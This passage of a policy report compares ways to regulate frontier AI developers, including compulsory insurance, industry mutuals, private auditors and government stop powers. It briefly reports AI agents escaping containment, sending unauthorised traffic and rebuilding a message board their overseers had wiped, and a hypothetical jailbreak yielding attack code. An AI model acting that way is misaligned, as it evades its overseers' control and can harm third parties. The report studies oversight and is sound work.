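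Trout thinks other factors lead the larger companies to take too little care. A developer that spends months on safety research may fall behind its competitors, which can copy the results for free. An accident at one company could turn the public against all of them, but the careless company would suffer only part of that damage. The founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident. An insurer does not share in the winning developer's profits, so it can concentrate on avoiding claims.

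These problems are worst for rare, large accidents that hurt people other than the developer's customers. Customers will abandon a chatbot that keeps making mistakes, but the victims of a cyberattack may never have bought anything from the developer. Research on pollution fits this pattern. Insurance seems to have reduced harm from large accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, but it sometimes made companies more careless about small, frequent pollution.

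The insurer also needs a reason to act as a regulator. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Specialised insurers learn more about the industry they cover. If the law requires victims to prove carelessness, an insurer can save money by helping its client hide the evidence. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

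### One insurer for a few developers

A badly designed requirement could achieve very little. Trout expects that if Congress made many AI companies carry $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm, insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes where they could, and wait to learn about the risk from claims. The largest companies would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent.

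Trout would instead require only the leading developers to carry insurance, perhaps $2 billion or more each, against catastrophes named in the law. Developers could not use captives (insurers they own themselves), and insurers would need a strong financial rating. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell such policies. Trout's contacts suggested that these insurers might charge 6–10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, but would offer little above $500 million.

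The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. If they didn't, the government would make insurance companies form a joint pool, which would charge more. A mutual returns its surplus to its members, so they all save money when one of them prevents an accident. The mutual could also borrow engineers from the developers, who have most of the expertise.

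A single insurer has more reason to pay for safety research than competing insurers do, because no rival can take its clients after it has made them safer. A post for the Institute for Law & AI compares this with fire insurance. Homeowners who fireproof their houses also protect their neighbours but aren't paid for that benefit, whereas a company that insures the whole street saves on claims from every house.

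The drawback is that developers would own the company that inspects them. They would have their own money at stake, but five competitors might still agree to put low premiums ahead of strict inspections. They could also shut down a new competitor by refusing to insure it, because the law would require cover. A rejected developer would need a quick appeal to a public body, much as a broker can appeal a FINRA decision to the SEC.

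| | Weil | Trout |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | Competing insurers, in their policies | One specialised insurer, for catastrophes that the law names |
| Who examines? | The insurer or a firm it hires | The insurer, possibly with engineers on loan from developers |
| Who pays? | Developers, through premiums | Developers, through premiums |
| Who can stop a model? | The insurer, indirectly, by withdrawing required cover | The insurer, in the same way, with no competitor to replace it |
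| Who reviews the insurer? | Insurance regulators | Insurance regulators and rating agencies |

### Nuclear insurance

American nuclear plants have both a mutual and a pool of ordinary insurers. In the 1950s, utilities were reluctant to build reactors without insurance, and insurers would not offer it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 got the industry started by capping liability. NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a July 2025 guide from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes who would now pay for damage outside a plant:

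- American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, pays the first $500 million. This is a lifetime limit for each site, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance*. The average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year.
- The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the next $15 billion or so, up to about $158 million per reactor. They pay only after an accident.
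- If that is not enough, a surcharge can add up to about $7.9 million per reactor.
- Congress decides whether to provide more relief after that.

If an accident did $5 billion of damage, the pool would pay $500 million and the owners would split the other $4.5 billion, at about $47 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors, none of them involved in the accident, would owe about $474 million.

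That should give owners a strong interest in how others run their plants. But Trout points out that Congress introduced the shared charge in 1975, and that owners created an effective body to police one another only after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. This casts doubt on Weil's suggestion that all frontier developers should share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes, because a charge that companies may never have to pay is easier to ignore than a yearly premium.

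Private insurers already covered Three Mile Island when the accident happened, but their inspections had not prevented it. The insurers handled the aftermath well, advancing living expenses to evacuated families and eventually paying about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

The industry then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the advice of a presidential panel, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO inspects plants, grades them and recommends improvements. It had 27 members in about 2007, according to an NRC document, which describes the arrangement as self-regulation through peer review. The utilities oversee INPO, but they gave it authority to press each of them to change.

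INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but insurance also gives plant owners some financial reason to cooperate with it. The NRC requires owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance to stabilise and clean up each site after an accident. Only one company sells it, a mutual called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). Trout reports that owners must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and that INPO's inspections affect their premiums. An owner that left INPO could therefore lose the insurance the NRC requires.

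NEIL's members also share losses. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2014) for the South Texas Project, a nuclear plant, sets a premium of $4.785 million for the year and lists a possible later charge of $47.85 million, ten times the premium.

Trout considers the nuclear insurance system an unusually successful case of self-regulation and thinks it shows the advantage of mutuals. But the comparison with ordinary insurers is imperfect, because they cover harm to the public, while the property policies of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) protect its members' own plants. An AI mutual would have to cover harm to the public, so its owners would have less reason to be strict. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also inspecting plants throughout, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from insurance.

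The evidence on pricing is more encouraging. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected about one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated one in every 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers' estimate was closer. The insurers had very few accidents to learn from, so prices can be useful even when data is scarce.

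### Losses too large to pay

No insurer can cover the worst disasters. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If better safeguards cut the yearly chance of an AI disaster that size from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, they would prevent an average of $8 billion in harm a year. But a developer with $20 billion of cover would save only about $10 million a year in premiums.

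European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to withstand a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence, so a disaster with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in a given year could still bankrupt an insurer.

Weil accepts that an insurer has no more at stake in such cases than a paid auditor. The article proposes making insurers disclose their risk assessments and holding them liable for false ones. The government could share extreme losses, as it does for terrorism, where the law caps total payments at $100 billion a year. Courts could also award punitive damages after a near miss, so a developer would pay for a catastrophe it almost caused.

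Weil also argues that precautions against ordinary claims help to prevent catastrophes. The argument is plausible for escapes like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, since better containment would prevent both small and large incidents. It is less convincing for biological weapons. A safeguard that stops a model from explaining how to make a virus may prevent no ordinary claims, so an insurer with a $20 billion limit would have little reason to demand it.

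### Sparse data and failures that spread

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect AI insurers to repeat the failures of cyber insurance. Companies kept most attacks secret, so insurers had little data. Insurers relied on questionnaires that missed technical details, partly because thorough inspections might have driven clients to competitors. They based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so clients that improved their security often paid no less. Lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards were in place, in case the information came up in court.

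Trout replies that cyber insurers have set their overall prices fairly well. In 2017 they paid out only about 32% of their premiums, even though the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion. But this does not answer the objection, because an insurer can profit without making its clients any safer. Trout's better reply is that even crude premiums would discourage a developer from growing recklessly if they rose with the size of its operations.

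Insurers are worst at handling risks they have not foreseen. Before September 11, 2001, they usually covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. An unexpected kind of AI accident could have the same effect. If insurers then stopped offering cover, every developer might have to stop work, including those that had done nothing wrong.

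Some insurers are already excluding AI from their ordinary policies. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends a federal database of AI incidents, because insurers need to know how often losses happen and what they cost. Schwarcz and Wolff also want the government to require incident reports, and think regulators waited far too long to require them for cyberattacks.

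Insurers may also be unable to pay if many failures happen at once. A fire insurer can pay its claims because few of its clients' houses burn on the same day. But one flaw in a model could affect thousands of businesses at once, and one method of attack might work on several developers' models. If five developers each had a $2 billion policy with a mutual that held $4 billion, the mutual could pay two full claims but not five. It could ask its members for more money, as NEIL can, but they might all be in financial trouble at the same time.

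NEIL is heavily exposed to single accidents even though it insures the whole industry. Weiss Ratings reports in *Nuclear Electric Ins Ltd* that NEIL has about $4 billion in capital, and considers its largest exposure to one risk, 43.1% of that capital, excessive. AM Best, another rating agency, views NEIL more favorably and affirmed its "excellent" rating in 2024 (Captive International, *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed*, 2024).

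### What the government would still have to do

Weil is too optimistic in expecting that officials could supervise insurers without expert knowledge of AI. To decide whether a developer needs $2 billion or $20 billion of cover, they would have to know roughly how much damage its models could do. They would also need experts to examine the catastrophic risks that premiums leave out.

Legislators and courts would have to define what developers are liable for, since an insurer has no reason to prevent harm that nobody can claim for. The law would also have to punish developers that operated without insurance, including those that used their models only internally.

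Most importantly, insurance cannot replace the power to order a developer to stop. An insurer might hesitate to drop a client that pays it $100 million a year, and cancelling the policy would not recall weights that the developer had already published. A public authority would still need to issue emergency orders. The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) reports that even Kvist, the founder of AIUC, thinks governments should keep regulating catastrophic risks such as biological weapons.

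INPO has depended on public authority too. Trout recounts that it once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by leaking damaging information to the NRC, which could revoke the plant's licence.

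## Evidence from industries that use private examiners

Most proposals for regulating AI would rely on private companies to examine developers, usually for a fee paid by the developer. Other industries have used private examiners for decades. The best evidence on how to organise them comes from India, where a randomised experiment changed how some pollution auditors were assigned work and paid. The evidence from credit ratings, company accounts, aircraft and medical devices is weaker and comes mostly from scandals.

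### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times, samples the wastewater and chimney smoke, and reports to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules already had safeguards like those in American AI bills. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for false reports, and could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row.

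Factories chose their auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the board. It covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform made four changes:

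- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings.

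Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at some factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that only 41% did. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory meeting the limit.

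The reform cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better auditors.

Factories under the reform also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) about six months after the last audits. The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if a few extreme readings are given less weight. The improvement came mainly from cleaner wastewater at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

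The board's penalties probably explain this pattern, since factories just above the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The board threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in under 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, and in over 70% when it was more than ten times the limit.

### Which change deserves the credit

The factories in the reformed group got all the changes together, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of each one. Duflo and colleagues do have some separate evidence on paying auditors for accuracy. When this bonus began at the start of a year, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump among factories under the old system. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, although something else could have changed at the same time.

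The evidence for rechecking is more tentative. Audit firms whose work had recently been rechecked also became more accurate at factories under the old system, perhaps because they thought the colleges might check there too. More money alone does not seem to have made auditors honest, since firms that worked under both systems kept misreporting under the old one.

The experiment did not separately estimate the effects of random assignment and the central fund, so it does not show whether a law that required only random assignment would work. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. If factories could still choose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would get more work even with some rechecking. Without rechecking, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still write a false report.

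Gujarat kept part of the reform. In 2015 the board began requiring random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and it also adopted a predetermined fee, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national audit rules that require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines.

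### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is a private company's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay, with AAA as the top grade. Investors used to pay for ratings, but in 1970 the agencies began charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, according to the Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Issuers wanted high ratings and could take their business to another agency.

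Before the 2008 crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate them. Moody's gave its AAA rating to 42,625 of these securities between 2000 and 2007. Its revenue from rating complex products grew by 523% from 1998 to 2007, according to the head of the official crisis inquiry, quoted in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. The Senate report found that, from July 2007, the two agencies downgraded the vast majority of their AAA mortgage ratings to junk.

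Payment by issuers was probably not the only cause, since rising house prices had hidden the weakness of many loans. But analysts at both agencies knew the risks were growing. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of two agencies that rated the same companies. One agency charged issuers and the other charged investors, and their ratings differed more when the agency that charged issuers had more business at stake.

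The law made the problem worse by requiring some banks, insurers and pension funds to hold highly rated securities, so they needed the rating whether or not they trusted it. A safe harbour for certified AI developers could create similar demand for careless certificates. Congress had also barred the SEC from examining the substance of the agencies' rating models, so no regulator could correct a bad method. According to Banker & Tradesman, the 2010 reforms did little to change who pays for ratings.

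### Inspecting the accountants

Companies also choose and pay the auditors of their accounts. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former SEC chairmen wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require this and instead created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to recheck auditors' work. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and publishes a report on each firm.

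The main figure in these reports is the deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. A deficiency does not necessarily mean the audited company's accounts were wrong. In PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), 8 of 64 audits were deficient, but the inspectors identified none in which KPMG's opinion had proved incorrect. The inspectors chose 48 of the 64 audits because those audits looked risky, so the rate for all of KPMG's audits could be much lower.

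The rates for the four largest firms have changed a lot. The figures for 2020 and 2021 come from Thomson Reuters, and the later ones from CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026).

| Inspection year | Deficient audits among those inspected |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Smaller firms did worse. Bill Flook of Checkpoint News reported 2025 rates of 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton. Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the audits of brokerage firms they examined that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

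George Kramer, a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, doubts in the CLS Blue Sky Blog article that the four largest firms really improved so much in 2025. He puts the odds that the fall from 20% to 8% was chance at 1 in 14,000. The PCAOB published a staff study explaining the previous year's improvement but has not done so for this much larger one. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent forty years at Ernst & Young, according to Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026). Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5%.

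Kramer acknowledges that any explanation is speculative, because firms' challenges to draft findings are secret by law. The 12% rate in 2020 also shows that the rate can be low without the recent political pressure. But enforcement has weakened too. Cornerstone Research counted 28 completed cases against auditors in 2025 before the previous chair left in July, and only five afterwards.

Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether auditors improved or inspectors became more lenient. They would have the same problem interpreting the findings of an AI regulator that rechecked verifiers' work if that regulator lost its independence from the executive. The FRONTIER Act would create this risk, because the commerce secretary would appoint the official who supervises verifiers.

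Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that Logothetis now wants inspectors to focus less on individual audits and more on each firm's system of quality control. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy similarly recommend certifying an AI developer's processes instead of a single model. The change at the PCAOB could leave the public with less information about auditors, because the board is not allowed to publish its criticisms of a firm's quality control if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

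### Boeing's own examiners

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers do some of the certification work on their own aircraft. At Boeing, employees called authorised representatives did this work. The House Transportation Committee (2020) described their conflicts of interest as inherent, since they examined their employer's aircraft on the FAA's behalf.

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor led new flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. According to Business Jet Traveler, authorised representatives had raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation but had not passed them on to the FAA. Some of these warnings dated from 2016, and they did not lead to adequate design changes.

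The FAA's own checks also failed. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports a House committee's finding that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. Hiring more government experts would not have solved this problem, because managers could have overruled them too.

Delegation does not always fail. Flying became very safe during decades when manufacturers did much of this work. But the 737 MAX met the FAA's requirements, and the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, concluded that it was "compliant and not safe", according to Good Morning America. An examiner who only checks requirements can miss a danger that the rule-writers did not expect.

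The internal teams that AI companies promised to set up under the White House accord will have the same conflict of interest as Boeing's representatives, and less contact with the government. The FRONTIER Act handles this better because it requires verifiers to send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time. Requiring officials to publish their reasons when they overrule their own scientists would make warnings harder to suppress.

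### The PIP breast implants

In Europe, private companies called notified bodies certify many medical devices before they go on sale. The manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body. For implants, the notified body examined the design and the manufacturer's quality system, then issued a certificate (Jones Day, *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies*, 2019).

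The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland to certify its breast implants, but secretly filled many of them with cheaper industrial silicone. Medical Xpress (2013) reported that more than 16,000 women had their implants removed, although health officials did not think the implants were toxic or caused breast cancer. Victims' lawyers complained that TÜV had never checked the actual implants, and TÜV replied that checking them was never its job.

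The European Court of Justice (2017) largely agreed with TÜV. It held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at a manufacturer's business records. They had to investigate only if they had evidence of a problem, and an examiner who never tests the product is unlikely to find such evidence.

TÜV paid little in Germany for missing the PIP breast implant fraud. Courts there dismissed claims in more than 240 decisions, according to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023). French courts disagreed. One found that a thorough inspection could have uncovered the fraud, according to CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*, while an appeal court in Versailles cleared TÜV in 2021. Examiners have little reason to look for fraud if they never pay for missing it, although making TÜV pay may seem harsh because it was itself a victim.

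An AI developer could similarly give its verifier a safer version of a model than the one its customers or employees use. To prevent this, the verifier could test the model through an ordinary customer account without warning the developer. The verifier would also need unannounced access to the developer's servers, because customers cannot reach internal models.

### How far the lessons apply to AI

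The four scandals cannot show how often private examiners fail, because Congress seldom investigates certifications that went well. The Gujarat study provides much stronger evidence, but it covers one industry over two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply elsewhere, and that auditors might eventually have colluded with the people who rechecked their work.

Even so, an AI law could adopt random assignment and a central fund fairly easily, because neither requires agreement about how to test a model. But Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while the United States might start with three verifiers. A verifier would also need months to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for complicated work. A three-year assignment would give the verifier time to learn the developer's systems without having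 to please the developer to keep the job.

With so few AI verifiers, officials would have to recheck a larger share of the verifiers' work. An audit team in Gujarat could take on up to 15 factories a year. If each audit had a 20% chance of being rechecked, a team with that many factories would have about a 96% chance of at least one recheck a year. At the same rate, an AI verifier that wrote two reports a year on each of two clients would have only a 59% chance. But if verifiers wrote only about ten reports a year in total, the government could afford to recheck them all.

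A recheck of an AI test would be harder to interpret. The colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants in the same places, using the same methods as the auditors, so a consistent gap between their readings was a sign of dishonesty or poor work. But two honest teams testing an AI model could get different results because one thought of a better jailbreak. Government scientists could repeat a verifier's recorded tests on a saved copy of the model, which would expose invented results. They could also check, as the PCAOB does, whether the verifier had enough evidence for its conclusion, though neither check would find a danger nobody thought to test for.

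Paying verifiers more when their results match the government's runs into the same difficulty, because they might run only the tests they expect officials to run. It would be fairer to base bonuses on finding planted weaknesses, since officials would know the right answer. Other penalties do not depend on a precise score. A regulator could revoke the licence of a verifier that invented results or hid a warning, and courts could make it pay for some of the harm. The FRONTIER Act allows regulators to revoke licences but almost rules out making verifiers pay for harm.

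Audits don't help much if nobody acts on the findings. The Gujarat factories that cut their pollution were mainly those that faced closure or the loss of their electricity. Under Illinois's law, the state could impose only a small fine on an AI developer after an audit found problems.

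## The same three situations under each design

The designs are easier to compare on the same facts. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in yearly revenue, spends $15 billion a year on AI, and plans to release a model on March 15. Training took 3 × 10^26 operations, above every computing threshold in the proposals. On March 1, an outside examiner reports that testers got past the model's safeguards in 40 of 200 attempts and obtained working code for attacking software that water companies use. The developer replies that a weaker model already on sale can write similar code, so the release would add little danger. Assume each proposal is law and fully staffed.

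### A warning two weeks before release

Under the White House accord, the developer could release the model on March 15. The board committee that receives the auditor's report has no deadline for getting the problem fixed, and the government has no right to see the report. The release wouldn't break any law, so there would be no penalty and nothing to appeal.

The release could also go ahead under OpenAI's plan, but customers would know about the warning. CAISI would be the examiner, and the developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded. The plan would require another evaluation only when a later version crossed a set threshold, so a safeguard that engineers wrote on March 14 might reach the public before any outsider had checked it.

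State audits would probably come at the wrong time. Illinois requires one a year, so the next might be months away. The auditor would check whether the developer had kept its own promises. California's verification organisations assess only the companies that hire them. Neither law lets the state delay the release.

The FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, has a timetable for such disagreements, but it is too slow for this one:

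- **March 1:** The verifier sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer.
- **March 15:** The developer's written response is due, on the day of the release.
- **March 22:** The verifier must say whether the response is good enough.
- **March 31:** The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Customers might use the model for two weeks before they could read the warning. The under secretary who licenses verifiers could order another assessment to check the finding. That makes sense when two competent teams disagree, but it would not delay the release.

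Only the commerce secretary could do that, by deciding that the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". If the verifier thought so on March 1, it would have to refer the case by March 4. The secretary could restrict part of the release, for example by limiting the model to approved security firms. A provisional order served on March 10 could last until April 24, and final orders could follow for 90 days at a time. The developer could apply to have the order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days.

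The developer's main argument is that a weaker chatbot could write the same code, but this might not be an excuse under the bill. The bill excludes information that people can already find in similar form, but only if they can find it in a source other than a foundation model (a general model that companies can adapt to many tasks).

Under Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the evaluator would publish its objection and an agency could sue, but the agency would need to show that the developer's models "as deployed" pose a significant risk. A court might apply this standard to a planned release, or might make the agency wait until March 15 and then ask for a restriction. Congress could settle the question by adding a few words about planned releases.

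The European Commission could request a restriction or withdrawal, which the developer could challenge in the EU courts. But the Commission would have only two weeks, and it has spent months questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their hacking incidents. Sunstein's commission would also have to act before March 15, by issuing an emergency order.

The model's release is automatically delayed only where the developer needs permission. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the model would stay off the market until the new department approved it or a court overturned a refusal. Hassabis's Standards Body would have a similar effect once its tests became compulsory, but until then a developer could ignore a bad result.

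In Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market, the examiner would also be the regulator and could order a fix. The developer might look for a more lenient regulator before March 15. An insurer could threaten not to renew the developer's policy. But Weil would have insurers reassess a developer when it starts a large training run or publishes a model's weights, so an ordinary release might go ahead under the existing policy.

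### The same model inside the company

Suppose the developer cancels the release and gives the model only to its own engineers, who let it run experiments for days at a time. Customers can't misuse it, but a spy could still steal it, or agents running on it could break into another company's systems.

Developers may not notice such problems quickly. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from agents in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting. A company can report to a regulator only what it has noticed, so an outside examiner also needs to see the logs.

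The FRONTIER Act covers internal use most clearly, because it lets the secretary suspend such use on the same terms as a public release. The Sanders-Casar bill would also cover the model, because a company would need a charter to build it and could not legally possess a model with any of the banned traits.

Other proposals would let outsiders examine the model, but it is unclear whether the outsiders could stop it. OpenAI wants certified assessors to review powerful internal models and send the findings to CAISI. But its rule on incident reports mentions only "deployed models", so a developer might not have to report an escape during internal use. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI was working on a reporting framework that would include internal use. OpenAI had also required its Astra model to pass an alignment evaluation before more employees could use it. Both measures are voluntary,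 and OpenAI decides whether a model passes.

Anthropic's six-monthly risk reports would cover an internal model if it was substantially riskier than the models on sale. The independent evaluator could test it too. The June framework leaves open whether the agency could block internal use, though Amodei's November outline would allow the agency to do so. Hassabis is also unclear about internal models.

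The European Commission can remove a model from the EU market, but this one was never on sale there. Hadfield's registry has a similar limit because its "off-switch" works through customers. Illinois's auditor should examine internal risks but cannot order the company to stop. Under the accord, only the company's board would be sure to hear from the auditor.

An insurer that cancelled the developer's policy would stop the work only if the law also barred uninsured developers from using models internally.

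### Political pressure

Suppose the developer has refused to sell the model to the military, and the president wants to punish the developer by keeping the model off the market. The president could do this most easily under a licensing department, because officials could leave the application unanswered. Under Sunstein's plan, the president could replace commissioners who refused to act, although a court could still review the new commission's order.

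The FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to give written reasons and would not allow a second provisional order on the same facts. But court review normally has to wait for a final order, so even a badly justified provisional order might last 45 days. If the developer expected to lead the market for four months, it would lose more than a third of that time.

Court enforcement, an option in Anthropic's framework, offers better protection because officials would have to persuade a judge. The framework also suggests requiring an agency to treat equally capable models alike.

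OpenAI's plan contains no veto that could be abused, but it would bar federal agencies from using a model without a recognised safety evaluation. If CAISI deliberately missed its deadline, the developer could still sell to the public without penalty, but it might lose its government customers until another recognised evaluator had tested the model.

The White House accord does not let the government block a model either, but Commerce could use export controls, as it did in June. The officials who deal with the companies also answer to the president. Stan reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed on the accord's deadlines.

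If the examiner were private, officials would have to act indirectly, and could do so by overruling the Standards Body, threatening a private regulator's licence or demanding more insurance than anyone will sell. The European Commission would have to give the developer a hearing before fining it, but foreign governments could press the Commission to drop a case.

The opposite problem is harder to prevent. Suppose the developer is a political ally of the president, who wants the model on sale despite the examiner's warning. A licensing department would have to approve the model, but under most other designs officials could allow the sale by not acting. Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act let a developer challenge an order but give the public no way to challenge a failure to issue one.

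Publicity would be the main protection. Anthropic's evaluator would publish its own review. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general can sign up to receive verifiers' reports and referrals, so the commerce secretary could not easily hide a warning from them. The attorneys general could sue a developer that broke the reporting rules, but could not issue an emergency order.

### The designs side by side

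In this table, "silent" marks a point that a proposal leaves open.

| Design | Who writes the standard? | Who examines? | Who pays? | Who can stop a model? | Who reviews the regulator? | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | EU law, with details in a code of practice | The office and outside experts | EU budget | European Commission, in the EU market | EU courts and Parliament | Up to 3% of revenue |
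| White House accord | Each company | Its own team and an auditor it hires | The company | The company | Nobody | None |
| Sunstein's commission | The commission | Its investigators | Undecided | The commission, by emergency order | Courts | Civil fines |
| Sanders-Casar department | The department | The department | Normally taxpayers | The department, including internal use | Courts | Up to 20 years in prison for breaking the bans |
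| OpenAI's plan | CAISI, with developers | CAISI and private assessors | Taxpayers; developers for audits | The developer | A cabinet member | Silent on amounts |
| Anthropic's framework | Congress and an agency | The developer and an independent evaluator | Developers, a pooled fund or government | An agency, possibly through a court; silent on internal use | Courts | Rises with revenue; no figure |
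| Hassabis's Standards Body | The body | The body, with federal help | Mostly the industry | The body, once tests are compulsory; silent on internal use | A federal supervisor; silent on appeals | Silent |
| Regulatory market | Government sets outcomes; private regulators write rules | A licensed private regulator | The developer | The private regulator, backed by government penalties | A licensing agency | Fines; amounts silent |
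| California's SB 813 | The verification organisation, under state criteria | The same organisation, if hired | The company | Nobody | A state agency | None for staying out |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer, within legal limits | A yearly auditor | The developer | Nobody | The attorney general can read the audit | $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, under federal minimum rules | A licensed verifier | The developer | The commerce secretary, including internal use | Courts, Congress and its auditors | $10 million a day for breaking an order |
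| Compulsory insurance | Insurers | The insurer or a firm it hires | The developer | The insurer, by withdrawing cover | Insurance regulators | Loss of required cover |

The American designs that give regulators the most power over developers also tend to give the president the most influence, because the president can dismiss the officials in charge. A president has less control over private insurers and certifiers, but these companies depend on developers for income and may also depend on them for access to the models.

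Some designs do badly on both counts. The accord leaves the decision to the company, and export controls still let the executive shut down a model with little warning. Anthropic's version with court enforcement does better on both, because an agency could stop a dangerous model, but only if a judge agreed. This design would not help if the agency refused to bring a case.

Most private designs also need a public body when a developer refuses to cooperate. A regulatory market needs an agency to license the regulators and punish developers that don't hire one. The Standards Body needs a supervisor with the final say, and an insurer's refusal to cover a developer matters only if the law requires insurance.

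Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI companies start with a private contract that lets an outsider stop certain work. Their precedent is the New York clearing house, which examined its member banks before the United States had a central bank. It published its findings and suspended or expelled banks that failed the examination, and this work later became statutory. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect that legislation will eventually be necessary for AI too, because a company facing a costly stop could leave the contract or move the work abroad.

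Legislators have been more willing to require disclosure than to create stop powers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest bills failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. The American proposals with the strongest powers have therefore not been tried.

### What a stop power needs

A regulator can misuse its power to stop a model, or never use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues list rules to guard against both. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they may benefit if companies adopt their advice. They wrote the rules for a supervisor inside an AI company who could stop training runs above a stated size, the release of models above a stated level of ability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sandbox (a closed test environment). The rules would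 also suit a public regulator.

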